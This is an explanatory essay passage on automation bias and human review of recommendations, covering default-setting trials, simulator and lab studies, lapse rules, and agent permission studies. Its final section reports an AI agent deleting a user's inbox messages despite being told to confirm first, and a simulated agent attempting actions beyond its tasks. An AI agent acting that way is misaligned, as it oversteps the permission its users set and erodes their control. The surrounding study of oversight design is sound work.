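The total did fall in a study by Chiu, reported in *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* (Guilcher, Cimino and colleagues, 2023). After the default changed, the share of prescriptions for 30 pills fell from 39.7 to 12.9 percent, the share for 12 pills rose from 2.1 to 24.6 percent, and the median fell from 30 pills to 20. Refills didn't increase significantly, which is some reassurance that the smaller prescriptions were enough for most patients.

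### Surgeons who didn't notice

In October 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital system lowered the default on another opioid prescription from 30 doses to 12. The prescription was for patients aged 12 to 25 recovering from having their tonsils out, and the hospital deliberately didn't announce the change. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points.

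Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons a year after the change and report in *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* that none had noticed it. Ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses since the change, and several of those ten believed, wrongly in the researchers' view, that the new default hadn't affected how much they prescribed. One trainee reasoned that it couldn't have, because they hadn't noticed it. A senior surgeon thought defaults could guide busy trainees, "although not for me".

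The failure to notice may be less significant than it seems. Eleven of the 16 were trainees, who spend only three months at a time on that service, so some may never have seen the old default of 30. Others may have forgotten it by the time of the interview. No one can be sure whether the default influenced any single prescription, since a surgeon who wrote 12 might have chosen that number anyway. The influence appears in the comparison between groups of patients, which no individual surgeon could see.

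Asking reviewers whether a recommendation influenced them is a poor test. A reviewer can answer honestly and still be wrong, because the answer depends on knowing what they would have done if the form had pre-selected a different option. If a reviewer says "I always make up my own mind," the auditor learns what the reviewer believes, but not whether the default changed any outcomes. To find that out, the office has to vary the default across similar cases and compare the results.

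Interviews are better at showing why people keep defaults. Some of the surgeons said they took the number on the form as a sign of what was normal or appropriate. One said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," referring to the hospital's records software. Another said that surgeons hurrying between operations would click the default. These answers fit the explanations that people treat defaults as advice and that keeping a default saves effort. The surgeons could give these answers without knowing that the number had changed.

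### When the default is wrong

The researchers who ran the hospital trials had good reason to think the new default was the better option, so they counted it as a success when clinicians kept it. But the same tendency to keep the default can leave a bad one in place. At Michigan, the form had offered 30 doses, although 12 would have met the needs of most of these patients.

Raban and colleagues describe a hospital that wanted to reduce unnecessary telemetry, the continuous remote monitoring of a patient's heartbeat. After it stopped pre-selecting telemetry on an order form, the share of patients with a telemetry order fell from 79.1 to 21.3 percent. Some of the patients who went without may have needed it. But if the hospital was right that much of the monitoring was unnecessary, its clinicians had been approving unnecessary telemetry for a large share of their patients, although they were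 free to remove it from the order.

None of these figures measures how well clinicians tell right defaults from wrong ones. In the hepatitis C trial, the patients without an order may have been exactly those who didn't need the test, or clinicians may have unticked the box more or less at random. The overall share of defaults kept is the same either way. Measuring how well clinicians make this distinction requires cases where the researcher already knows the right answer.

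Miguel Fonseca and Shaun Grimshaw tested pre-filled tax forms in an experiment with real taxpayers, some of whom received forms with the wrong figures. Taxpayers complied less when the form understated their income than when the figure was correct. Since people generally know roughly what they have earned, the experiment shows that they can leave a wrong default in place even when they have the information to correct it.

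The tax-form trial doesn't show that inattention was the reason people left understated incomes uncorrected. They pay less tax that way, and can blame the form if the tax authority finds out. A form that overstated income would test inattention better, because missing the error would cost the taxpayer money. Neither situation matches a caseworker's, because the claimant bears most of the consequences of an error in either direction.

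### Pre-selected AI outputs

None of these trials compared a pre-selected AI output with the same output displayed beside an empty form. Raban and colleagues excluded studies that used predictive algorithms or other machine learning, so the nine default changes they reviewed don't test this either. Laboratory experiments on AI suggestions typically vary whether people see the suggestion or how accurate it is, rather than whether it is pre-selected.

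The hospital results don't carry over directly to model recommendations, which vary from case to case, whereas a pre-ticked platelet count is the same for every patient on the form. Reviewers may already follow most recommendations shown only as text, so pre-selecting them could change fewer decisions. In Allegheny County, for example, staff agreed with most of the automatic flags, but there was no comparison group to show how often they would have agreed if the flags had been only notices.

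An office could run the missing test itself. It would keep the model and evidence the same and randomly assign each case to open either with the recommendation ticked or with the same recommendation stated in text and nothing ticked. Accepting and overriding should take the same number of clicks in both versions; otherwise the test could not separate the effect of pre-selection from the effect of effort. The office would then need to establish the correct outcome for a sample of cases and count how often reviewers accepted wrong recommendations under each design.

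Collecting enough wrong recommendations is difficult because a decent model makes few of them. Suppose reviewers accept 60 percent of wrong recommendations when they appear as text and 70 percent when they are already ticked. To detect that difference by the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection), a trial needs about 350 wrong recommendations in each group. If the model is wrong in 5 percent of cases, each group needs about 7,000 cases. An office that handles 1,000 cases a day would take 14 days to process both groups. The trial would take longer if a few reviewers handled most of the cases, since decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

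## Laboratory experiments on people checking AI suggestions

An office may need weeks to collect enough wrong recommendations to learn how often its reviewers accept them. Laboratory researchers avoid this wait by choosing cases with known answers, attaching a suggestion to each, making some suggestions wrong on purpose, and counting how many people accept the wrong ones.

### How the experiments work

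That count needs a comparison, because people also make mistakes when they work alone. Suppose 60 out of 100 people accept a forged document after a computer aid has passed it as genuine, and 20 out of another 100 accept it with no aid. The aid then accounts for about 40 of the 60 mistakes. Researchers usually make this comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the aid.

In another design, participants answer first, then see the AI's suggestion and can change their answer. Researchers can see who switched and whether switching helped. But people may stick with an answer they have already given, so this method can understate the influence of a suggestion that is on the screen from the start.

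Researchers also need to know what people do with correct suggestions. Someone who accepts every suggestion will miss all the planted errors and get everything else right. Accepting a wrong suggestion is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. A design change that reduces one often increases the other.

### Flight simulators

The early experiments came from aviation. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani compared two electronic checklists with a paper one in a simulation that involved shutting down an engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. They report that 75 percent of those pilots complied, while 25 percent of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

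Those percentages may be based on very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulator trial that tested two electronic checklists and a paper one with twelve airline crews. If the 1992 figures come from that trial and each checklist went to a third of the crews, 75 percent is three crews out of four and 25 percent is one. One of the electronic checklists marked completed items without waiting for the pilots to acknowledge them, which makes it similar to a pre-ticked box.

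In a larger, later experiment, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of the students, a programmed aid announced the events in a corner of the screen and named the button to press, but the students still had to press it themselves.

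Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The aid then did not flag six events and gave a false instruction on six others. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
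| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. It makes sense, since students without the aid had no false instruction to follow.)

Students with the aid made an omission error on about 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for those without it, and a commission error on about 65 percent of the false instructions. Even so, students with the aid did better over the whole session. The published abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those who had it is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed.

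Based on the table, each correct instruction added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure reduced them by about 0.51. If students kept relying on the aid to the same degree, its benefit would disappear once it failed on roughly 20 percent of events. In the experiment, it failed on 12 percent.

The aid announced 94 percent of events, but students guessed 81 percent on average, and they underrated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. Exaggerated faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer. But the students answered after the session, so some may have agreed as a way to explain their mistakes to themselves.

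### Pilots and radiologists

Professional pilots have much more training than students in a simulator, but they also followed a false alert in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine when the alerting system falsely indicated a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

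So the pilots knew the correct rule but didn't apply it. Reviewers could likewise score perfectly on an organisation's test of its procedure and still not follow it when reviewing recommendations.

In a 1998 experiment with pilots of highly automated aircraft, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how far pilots had to answer for their performance, and found that this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. This correlation is hard to interpret, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. If so, making a careless pilot feel accountable would achieve little.

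The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were absent. This matters for any office that relies on written reasons as proof of review. A caseworker who accepts a refusal without opening the file may later sincerely write that the payslips supported it.

Experience does not clearly protect people from errors when they use automated aids. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong recommendations lowered the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. In the 1998 experiment with pilots, by contrast, the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that novices follow an aid because they have little judgement of their own to compare it with, while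 experienced users stop watching because the equipment has so rarely failed.

### When a correction takes more work

The aids in the early flight experiments followed programmed rules. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to present-day office work, in which people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from documents. The 2,784 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the participant had to mark correct or incorrect.

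The researchers wrote the figures by hand instead of having an AI produce them during the experiment, and they modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. The figure was shown but not pre-selected, because participants had to choose an answer either way.

In *Bias in the Loop*, half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for participants who only had to flag the error. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The abstract of the paper's later version, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, mentions the increase in accepted errors but not the effect on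 accuracy.

The extra typing could lead people to accept more wrong figures without lowering their overall accuracy. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right. In a made-up example, 100 participants would judge 400 wrong figures and 300 right ones. If the extra typing led them to accept 16 more wrong figures but reject 30 fewer right ones, they would make 14 fewer mistakes in 700 judgements, raising accuracy by two percentage points.

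A form that requires a reason for every override may work in the same way, discouraging people from correcting bad recommendations and from changing good ones on a whim. An office that counts only the errors its reviewers let through will miss any good recommendations the form kept them from changing.

Accuracy of 68 percent was not impressive, because a participant who marked all seven figures as incorrect without looking at the tables would have scored 57 percent. Much of the difficulty came from the subject matter. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An emissions accountant would presumably catch more of those, so the experiment doesn't show reliably how many errors a professional would miss. It is stronger evidence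 that extra work discourages corrections, since survey researchers have repeatedly found that people give whichever answer spares them further questions.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The task favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so they may not make the best reviewers elsewhere. They also rejected more of the right figures, which would do far more harm in an office where nearly all recommendations are right. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey.

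Two other changes had no meaningful effect. Some participants were offered a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The offer was worth about 7.5 pence to a typical participant, on top of £1.95 for the task, so the result is weak evidence of what a performance review or a disciplinary hearing would do. The researchers also made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this didn't change how people treated the later ones. Participants may have judged each table afresh, as the researchers suggest, or many may have missed the early errors and so had no reason to become suspicious.

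The time spent on a single case is a poor guide to whether the reviewer got it right, so it is of limited use for identifying careless reviews. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. People who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better after adjustment for other differences.

Beck and colleagues compared ways of presenting suggestions. They had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say whether the suggestions helped or harmed.

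### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A recommendation can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy. Researchers detect such changes using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the person requires before saying yes.

Take a made-up fraud team that reviews 100 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones, first alone and then with recommendations.

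| | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged as fraud | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 16 | 153 |
| With recommendations | 84 | 31 | 153 |

The team is right 76.5 percent of the time in both rows. But with recommendations, it wrongly flags 15 more honest people.

To measure the change, call the share of frauds caught *H* and the share of honest claims flagged *F*. A function *Z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, and shares of 69 and 84 percent become about 0.5 and 1. Shares of 31 and 16 percent become about −0.5 and −1. Sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*) are then

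*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Without recommendations, the team has a sensitivity of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 and a criterion of −½ (0.5 − 1) = 0.25. With recommendations, its sensitivity is still 1.5, but its criterion falls to −0.25. The team now needs less evidence to allege fraud but is no better at recognising it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people in the UK, also recruited through Prolific. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One group had no help. Three groups saw recommendations generated in advance by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had calibrated to be right 70 percent of the time. Of these three, one got only the recommendation, one also got an explanation, and one could also explore alternative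 interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Participants who saw a recommendation still gave their own answers.

The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion than people working alone, by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with an explanation added. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't differ significantly from people working alone in criterion. That group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

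These shifts are smaller than the one in the fraud example, where the criterion fell by 0.5. The baseline criterion was also different. In Benk and Miller's analysis it was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say a theme was present. If sensitivity were 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.97 would mean finding about 32 of every 100 real themes instead of 25, and wrongly reporting 7 of every 100 absent themes instead of 5. That is a slight improvement when both mistakes are equally bad and both kinds of case are equally common.

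Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because it departs from the standard people apply when they work alone. Whether it does harm depends on the decision. A lower threshold might be welcome in screening scans for tumours but should worry someone accusing claimants of fraud. An accuracy figure would not reveal the change in either case.

The result could also have a less troubling explanation. If GPT-4 reported a theme more often than participants would have done themselves, following some of its recommendations would lower the measured criterion even if participants' general standard of evidence had not changed. An experiment could test this by varying how often the system recommends "yes" while keeping its accuracy the same.

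Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. These experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, and Benk and Miller call for studies of expert populations. Forensic examiners have formal standards of evidence and colleagues who may challenge their conclusions. Those might keep their criterion steady, or might make it easier for them to blame the software for their decisions.

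### Hiring recommendations and ranked lists

Both experiments used tasks with a correct answer. Many organisational decisions don't have one, so researchers have to look at patterns across many choices. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose among job applicants with AI-written résumés. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were. Participants showed little bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices matched them around 90 percent of the time.

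This is stronger evidence of influence than a high agreement rate alone because it includes a comparison with unaided choices. Auditors of an actual employer would usually lack that comparison, and would find biased decisions made by people who might have shown little bias without the software.

Recruiters may also see a ranked list that they can rearrange. This ranking is closer to a default, because applicants stay in the suggested order unless someone moves them. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) had people adjust such a list on a prototype dashboard that imitated an AI system. Participants paid more attention to applicants near the top. Those who spread their attention more evenly tended to search more thoroughly and make better selections.

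People often read any list from the top, so the extra attention may come from the order rather than from trust in the AI. Applicants at the bottom get less attention in either case. The experiment also can't show that telling recruiters to read evenly would improve their selections, because participants chose how to search and the more capable ones may have searched more. Reminding participants of their responsibility or of the AI's possible shortcomings didn't change how search patterns related to the quality of selections.

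### Rejecting good advice

Research on automation bias has mostly looked for over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues note that, of the studies they discuss that attribute automation bias to excessive trust, only one mentions the opposite tendency. That study, from 1997, used "disuse" for people's failure to use automation that would outperform them. Later researchers, including Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, used "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject a better algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

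In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, only 21 percent of participants accepted the AI's correct figure on one table, a case of under-reliance. To recognise that the figure was right, participants had to know two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Most of those who rejected it probably misunderstood the table rather than disliked algorithms. To reduce such errors, an office would need to teach reviewers the rules rather than build their trust in the software.

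The same experiment gives little support to the idea that early mistakes make people averse to an algorithm. Participants whose first three suggested figures were wrong later rejected slightly more correct ones, but the difference was so small that the researchers thought it might be spurious. Aversion may depend on learning that the algorithm was wrong, and participants who overlooked the errors never learned this.

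The importance of under-reliance depends on how often the system is right, and experiments with planted errors may understate its importance at work. Suppose reviewers accept 60 percent of wrong recommendations and reject 10 percent of right ones, and that each case has two possible outcomes. With the mix of right and wrong figures that Beck and colleagues scored, about 571 of 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. Review would reduce the number of wrong outcomes from 571 to about 386, so it would be well worth doing.

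In an office where only 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewers would let 30 errors through and create 95 new ones, for a total of 125 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 if they had accepted everything. Reviewers who rarely see a bad recommendation would probably become less ready to reject good ones, so they might create fewer new errors, but they might also stop catching the bad recommendations. The office's records would show 115 overrides, a rate of 11.5 percent. A manager could easily take this as a sign of good independent judgment, even though 95 of those overrides had turned a right outcome into a wrong one.

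## What happens when the reviewer does nothing

In most of the laboratory experiments, participants had to answer before moving on, but reviewers at work can run out of time, fall ill or never open a case. A lapse rule then determines the outcome, so an organisation that wants people to decide its cases must also choose what happens when they don't.

### Four lapse rules

When the deadline passes on an unreviewed case, the organisation can carry out the recommendation (approval by exception), leave the case waiting (approval by consent), hand it to someone else, or apply whichever outcome seems safer.

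An organisation that hands unanswered cases to another reviewer still needs a rule for when the last reviewer doesn't respond, because that person can also run out of time.

Which outcome is safer depends on who would be harmed. If a hospital removes computer access from everyone whose account a reviewer didn't check, it may lock out a nurse mid-shift. If it leaves those accounts active, a former employee may still be able to read patient records.

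A lapse rule can also change what reviewers do before the deadline. A reviewer who agrees with the default outcome can save effort by letting the deadline pass. No response can therefore mean either that the reviewer looked and agreed or that nobody looked.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a system sends one reviewer 60 cases an hour, and a proper review takes three minutes. The reviewer can complete 20 an hour, so after eight hours, 320 of the day's 480 cases are unreviewed. Those cases wait under approval by consent, but under approval by exception, the system carries out all 320 recommendations without review once their deadlines pass.

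The 320 waiting cases would take another 16 hours to review, so the reviewer starts the next day two days behind. The office needs three reviewers to keep up, because a single reviewer would have only one minute for each case.

To compare the lapse rules, suppose the 320 cases are benefit claims. The system recommends paying 240 and refusing 80. Five percent of each kind of recommendation are wrong, so 232 claimants are entitled to the money and 88 are not.

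| What happens to the 320 claims | Wrongly paid | Wrongly refused | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation takes effect | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| The claim waits | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| The claim goes to a colleague | 0 | 0 | 320, until the colleague finds 16 hours |
| The office pays, to protect claimants | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| The office refuses, to protect its budget | 0 | 232 | 0 |

Letting the claims wait produces no wrong decisions, but it leaves 232 people without money they are owed. The office could instead let recommended payments take effect and make recommended refusals wait. It would then wrongly pay 12 people and wrongly refuse nobody. Only 80 claims would wait, and reviewing them would take four hours.

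A backlog can also weaken approval by consent, because a reviewer can clear all 320 claims by approving them without opening the files. The outcomes, including the 16 mistakes, are then the same as under approval by exception. The main difference is that the office's records list the reviewer as having approved the claims.

Because errors tend to cluster, approval by exception can work better if the reviewer chooses carefully which cases to open. At the same error rate, the day's 480 claims include 24 wrong recommendations, and a random selection of 160 would contain about eight of them. Suppose half of the 24 are among 120 claims from self-employed people. A reviewer who opens those 120 and then 40 others would see about 13. The office still has to check some cases of every kind to find out where errors cluster.

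### Simulated drones and real pilots

Cummings and Mitchell used a drone simulation to compare approval by exception with three less automated designs. Twelve people took part, three for each design. One group had a text table of the mission schedule, another had a colour-coded timeline, and a third had the timeline plus suggestions for rescheduling when too much was about to happen at once. People in these three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the approval-by-exception group, the computer armed and fired them unless the operator vetoed the action within a window of up to 30 seconds.

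Each participant completed a calm session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13. Altogether, they destroyed eight targets that were no longer on the list, seven of them in the busy session. The exception group hit more wrong targets than the group with only a timeline and the group with a timeline and suggestions, but so did the group with the text table, the most manual of the four designs. The differences between the designs were not statistically significant.

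Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the exception group had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking the updated list. That may be right, but it can't explain the errors in the manual group, where people fired at removed targets themselves. Perhaps they were too busy to read the messages.

The experiment was too small to separate these explanations. In the busy session, each group of three had roughly nine chances to hit a wrong target. Even if one group had made five errors and another only one, a standard test would not have found the difference significant. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full technical report, gives a *p*-value of 0.878 for the comparison. If the design made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88 percent of the time.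 The report's executive summary nevertheless lists the greater number of wrong targets as a drawback of the exception design, without mentioning that the result was not significant.

The evidence that approval by exception saves time was better. Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones were idle or doing the wrong thing while needing the operator's attention, and the total was lowest in the exception group. People in that group also understood the current situation best, probably because they had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch. The group given rescheduling suggestions had the worst scores in the busy session. They kept asking for delays to prevent problems that might never have arisen, which added to their work.

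Cummings and Mitchell regard the design with suggestions as the closest of the four to approval by consent, though none matched it exactly. They contrast its poor result with a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, in which people supervising up to four simulated drones did better under approval by consent than under manual control or approval by exception. But a follow-up by Ruff's group in 2004 found no difference, so the simulations don't clearly show which approach is best.

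Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that needs their consent, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards approval by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were dealing with a less critical task. In a later simulator study, Olson and Sarter found that consent could fail because pilots often didn't notice conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially under time pressure, and so let it go ahead.

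### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work under either rule. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Cummings takes her figure of ten seconds for a veto from a 2003 Army report.

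*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot system since the late 1970s and led the Army's later efforts to improve operators' vigilance. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone made a launcher ready.

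The system would no longer fire if everyone did nothing, but making a launcher ready had become the last step before a shot. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and its missile struck the F-18. The order was in effect the decision to fire, although the officer did not regard it as one.

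The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was a strict form of approval by consent. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in that war, including one in which an aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. They report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, so not all of the mistakes were missed vetoes. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic mode the normal way to fight, and critics said the training drilled crews by rote instead of having them practise judgement. Crews trained this way might well approve a wrong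 shot as readily as they would fail to veto one.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

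Putting people more firmly in charge doesn't guarantee a better result either. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a similar system whose training and doctrine favour human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one.

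### A ten-minute limit in a simulated court

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule in favour of the person or company that sued, which is called a default judgment. The court still has to check that the claim meets certain requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 percent of defendants respond, so a court employee may be the only person who checks the claim for mistakes.

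*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff at the court it studied have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

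The researchers then built an assistant that uses a language model to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, with quotations from the court file as evidence. They recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had ten minutes per case. When the time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

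Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent for those without it, and took about a quarter less time. The next table covers 204 case reviews in each group. A "sound" case is one without the defect in that row.

| What the defect should have led to | Cases with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound cases passed without AI | Sound cases passed with AI |
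|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| An amended claim | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. For example, the rise from 73 to 82 percent means that students with the assistant caught nine of the 11 most serious defects instead of eight.

The lapse rule makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret because most requirements were satisfied. Each group made 1,428 judgements about individual requirements, and the right answer was "not satisfied" in only 89 of them. A student who did nothing for ten minutes per case would have missed every defect but still been right about 94 percent of the time, which matches the students who had the assistant and beats those who worked alone.

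Worledge and colleagues don't analyse how the rule affected their comparison. Students without the assistant were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each unfinished requirement counted as satisfied, which would lower the share of defects these students caught and raise the share of sound cases they passed. The rule could therefore exaggerate how much the assistant helped students find defects and understate how much it helped them pass sound cases. Marking unfinished requirements as "not satisfied" would have had the opposite effect.

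The distortion is probably small overall. The reported times average about six minutes per case without the assistant and a little over four with it, so the typical student finished well within the limit. But one lapse could still matter in the smaller groups. Only 18 cases called for a smaller judgment, so each defect missed because time ran out would lower the share caught by almost six percentage points.

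A shorter time limit would make the lapse rule matter more. If the students had had only four minutes, the average for court staff, those without the assistant would often have run out of time, and the website would have passed whatever they hadn't reached. Experienced staff may work faster, but the court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although the researchers found serious defects in six.

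### AI agents and permission given in advance

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as reading email, booking a trip and paying for it. Many agents ask the user before acting and wait for an answer, which is called approval by consent. To avoid constant requests, a user can often give standing approval, which is given once and covers later actions of the same kind. The agent then no longer has to wait, but the user is agreeing to actions without knowing exactly what they will be. There may also be no veto window, so the action goes ahead if the user does nothing.

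Approval by consent also depends on software that enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox. Her instruction was a request to the agent, and nothing outside the agent blocked deletions she hadn't approved.

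Yan studied how 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action. For another group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting some through and sending the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

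| | Approve every action | A model sorts first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Extra actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who set rules in advance blocked the fewest extra actions, but their "allow" rules, which let actions run automatically, were not the main reason. Only ten of their 140 rules were "allow", while 114 were "ask" and 16 were "never". Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and people approved the other 133 individually when the agent asked.

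It isn't clear why the rules group agreed so often. Some of the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received no requests, but that can't explain the whole gap. When the agent wanted to post publicly that the user was travelling, 15 of the 31 people in the rules group who received the request agreed, compared with seven of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. Even if the other four people in the rules group had been asked and had all refused, 43 percent of that group would have agreed, compared with 21 percent of the other. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt protected and looked less closely at each request, although the study didn't test this.

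Approving an extra action was not necessarily a mistake, since some people might have been happy to buy the lounge pass. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later added people only to the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison between groups. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in blocking remained statistically reliable only against the group that approved every action. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so they show little about how people respond after months of requests.

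People who use agents at work do face such requests for months. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they respond. The practitioners said their decisions depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and how well they knew the agent. How closely they looked depended on factors such as trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Like the surgeons interviewed about opioid defaults, they may not have noticed everything that influenced them.

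Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked. A tool that turned ten quick approvals into a standing approval could make this worse. If the user had stopped reading the requests after the third, the other seven approvals would be weak evidence of what the user wanted, but the tool would stop asking partly because of them.

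## Bail and immigration detention: what changed when the recommendation changed

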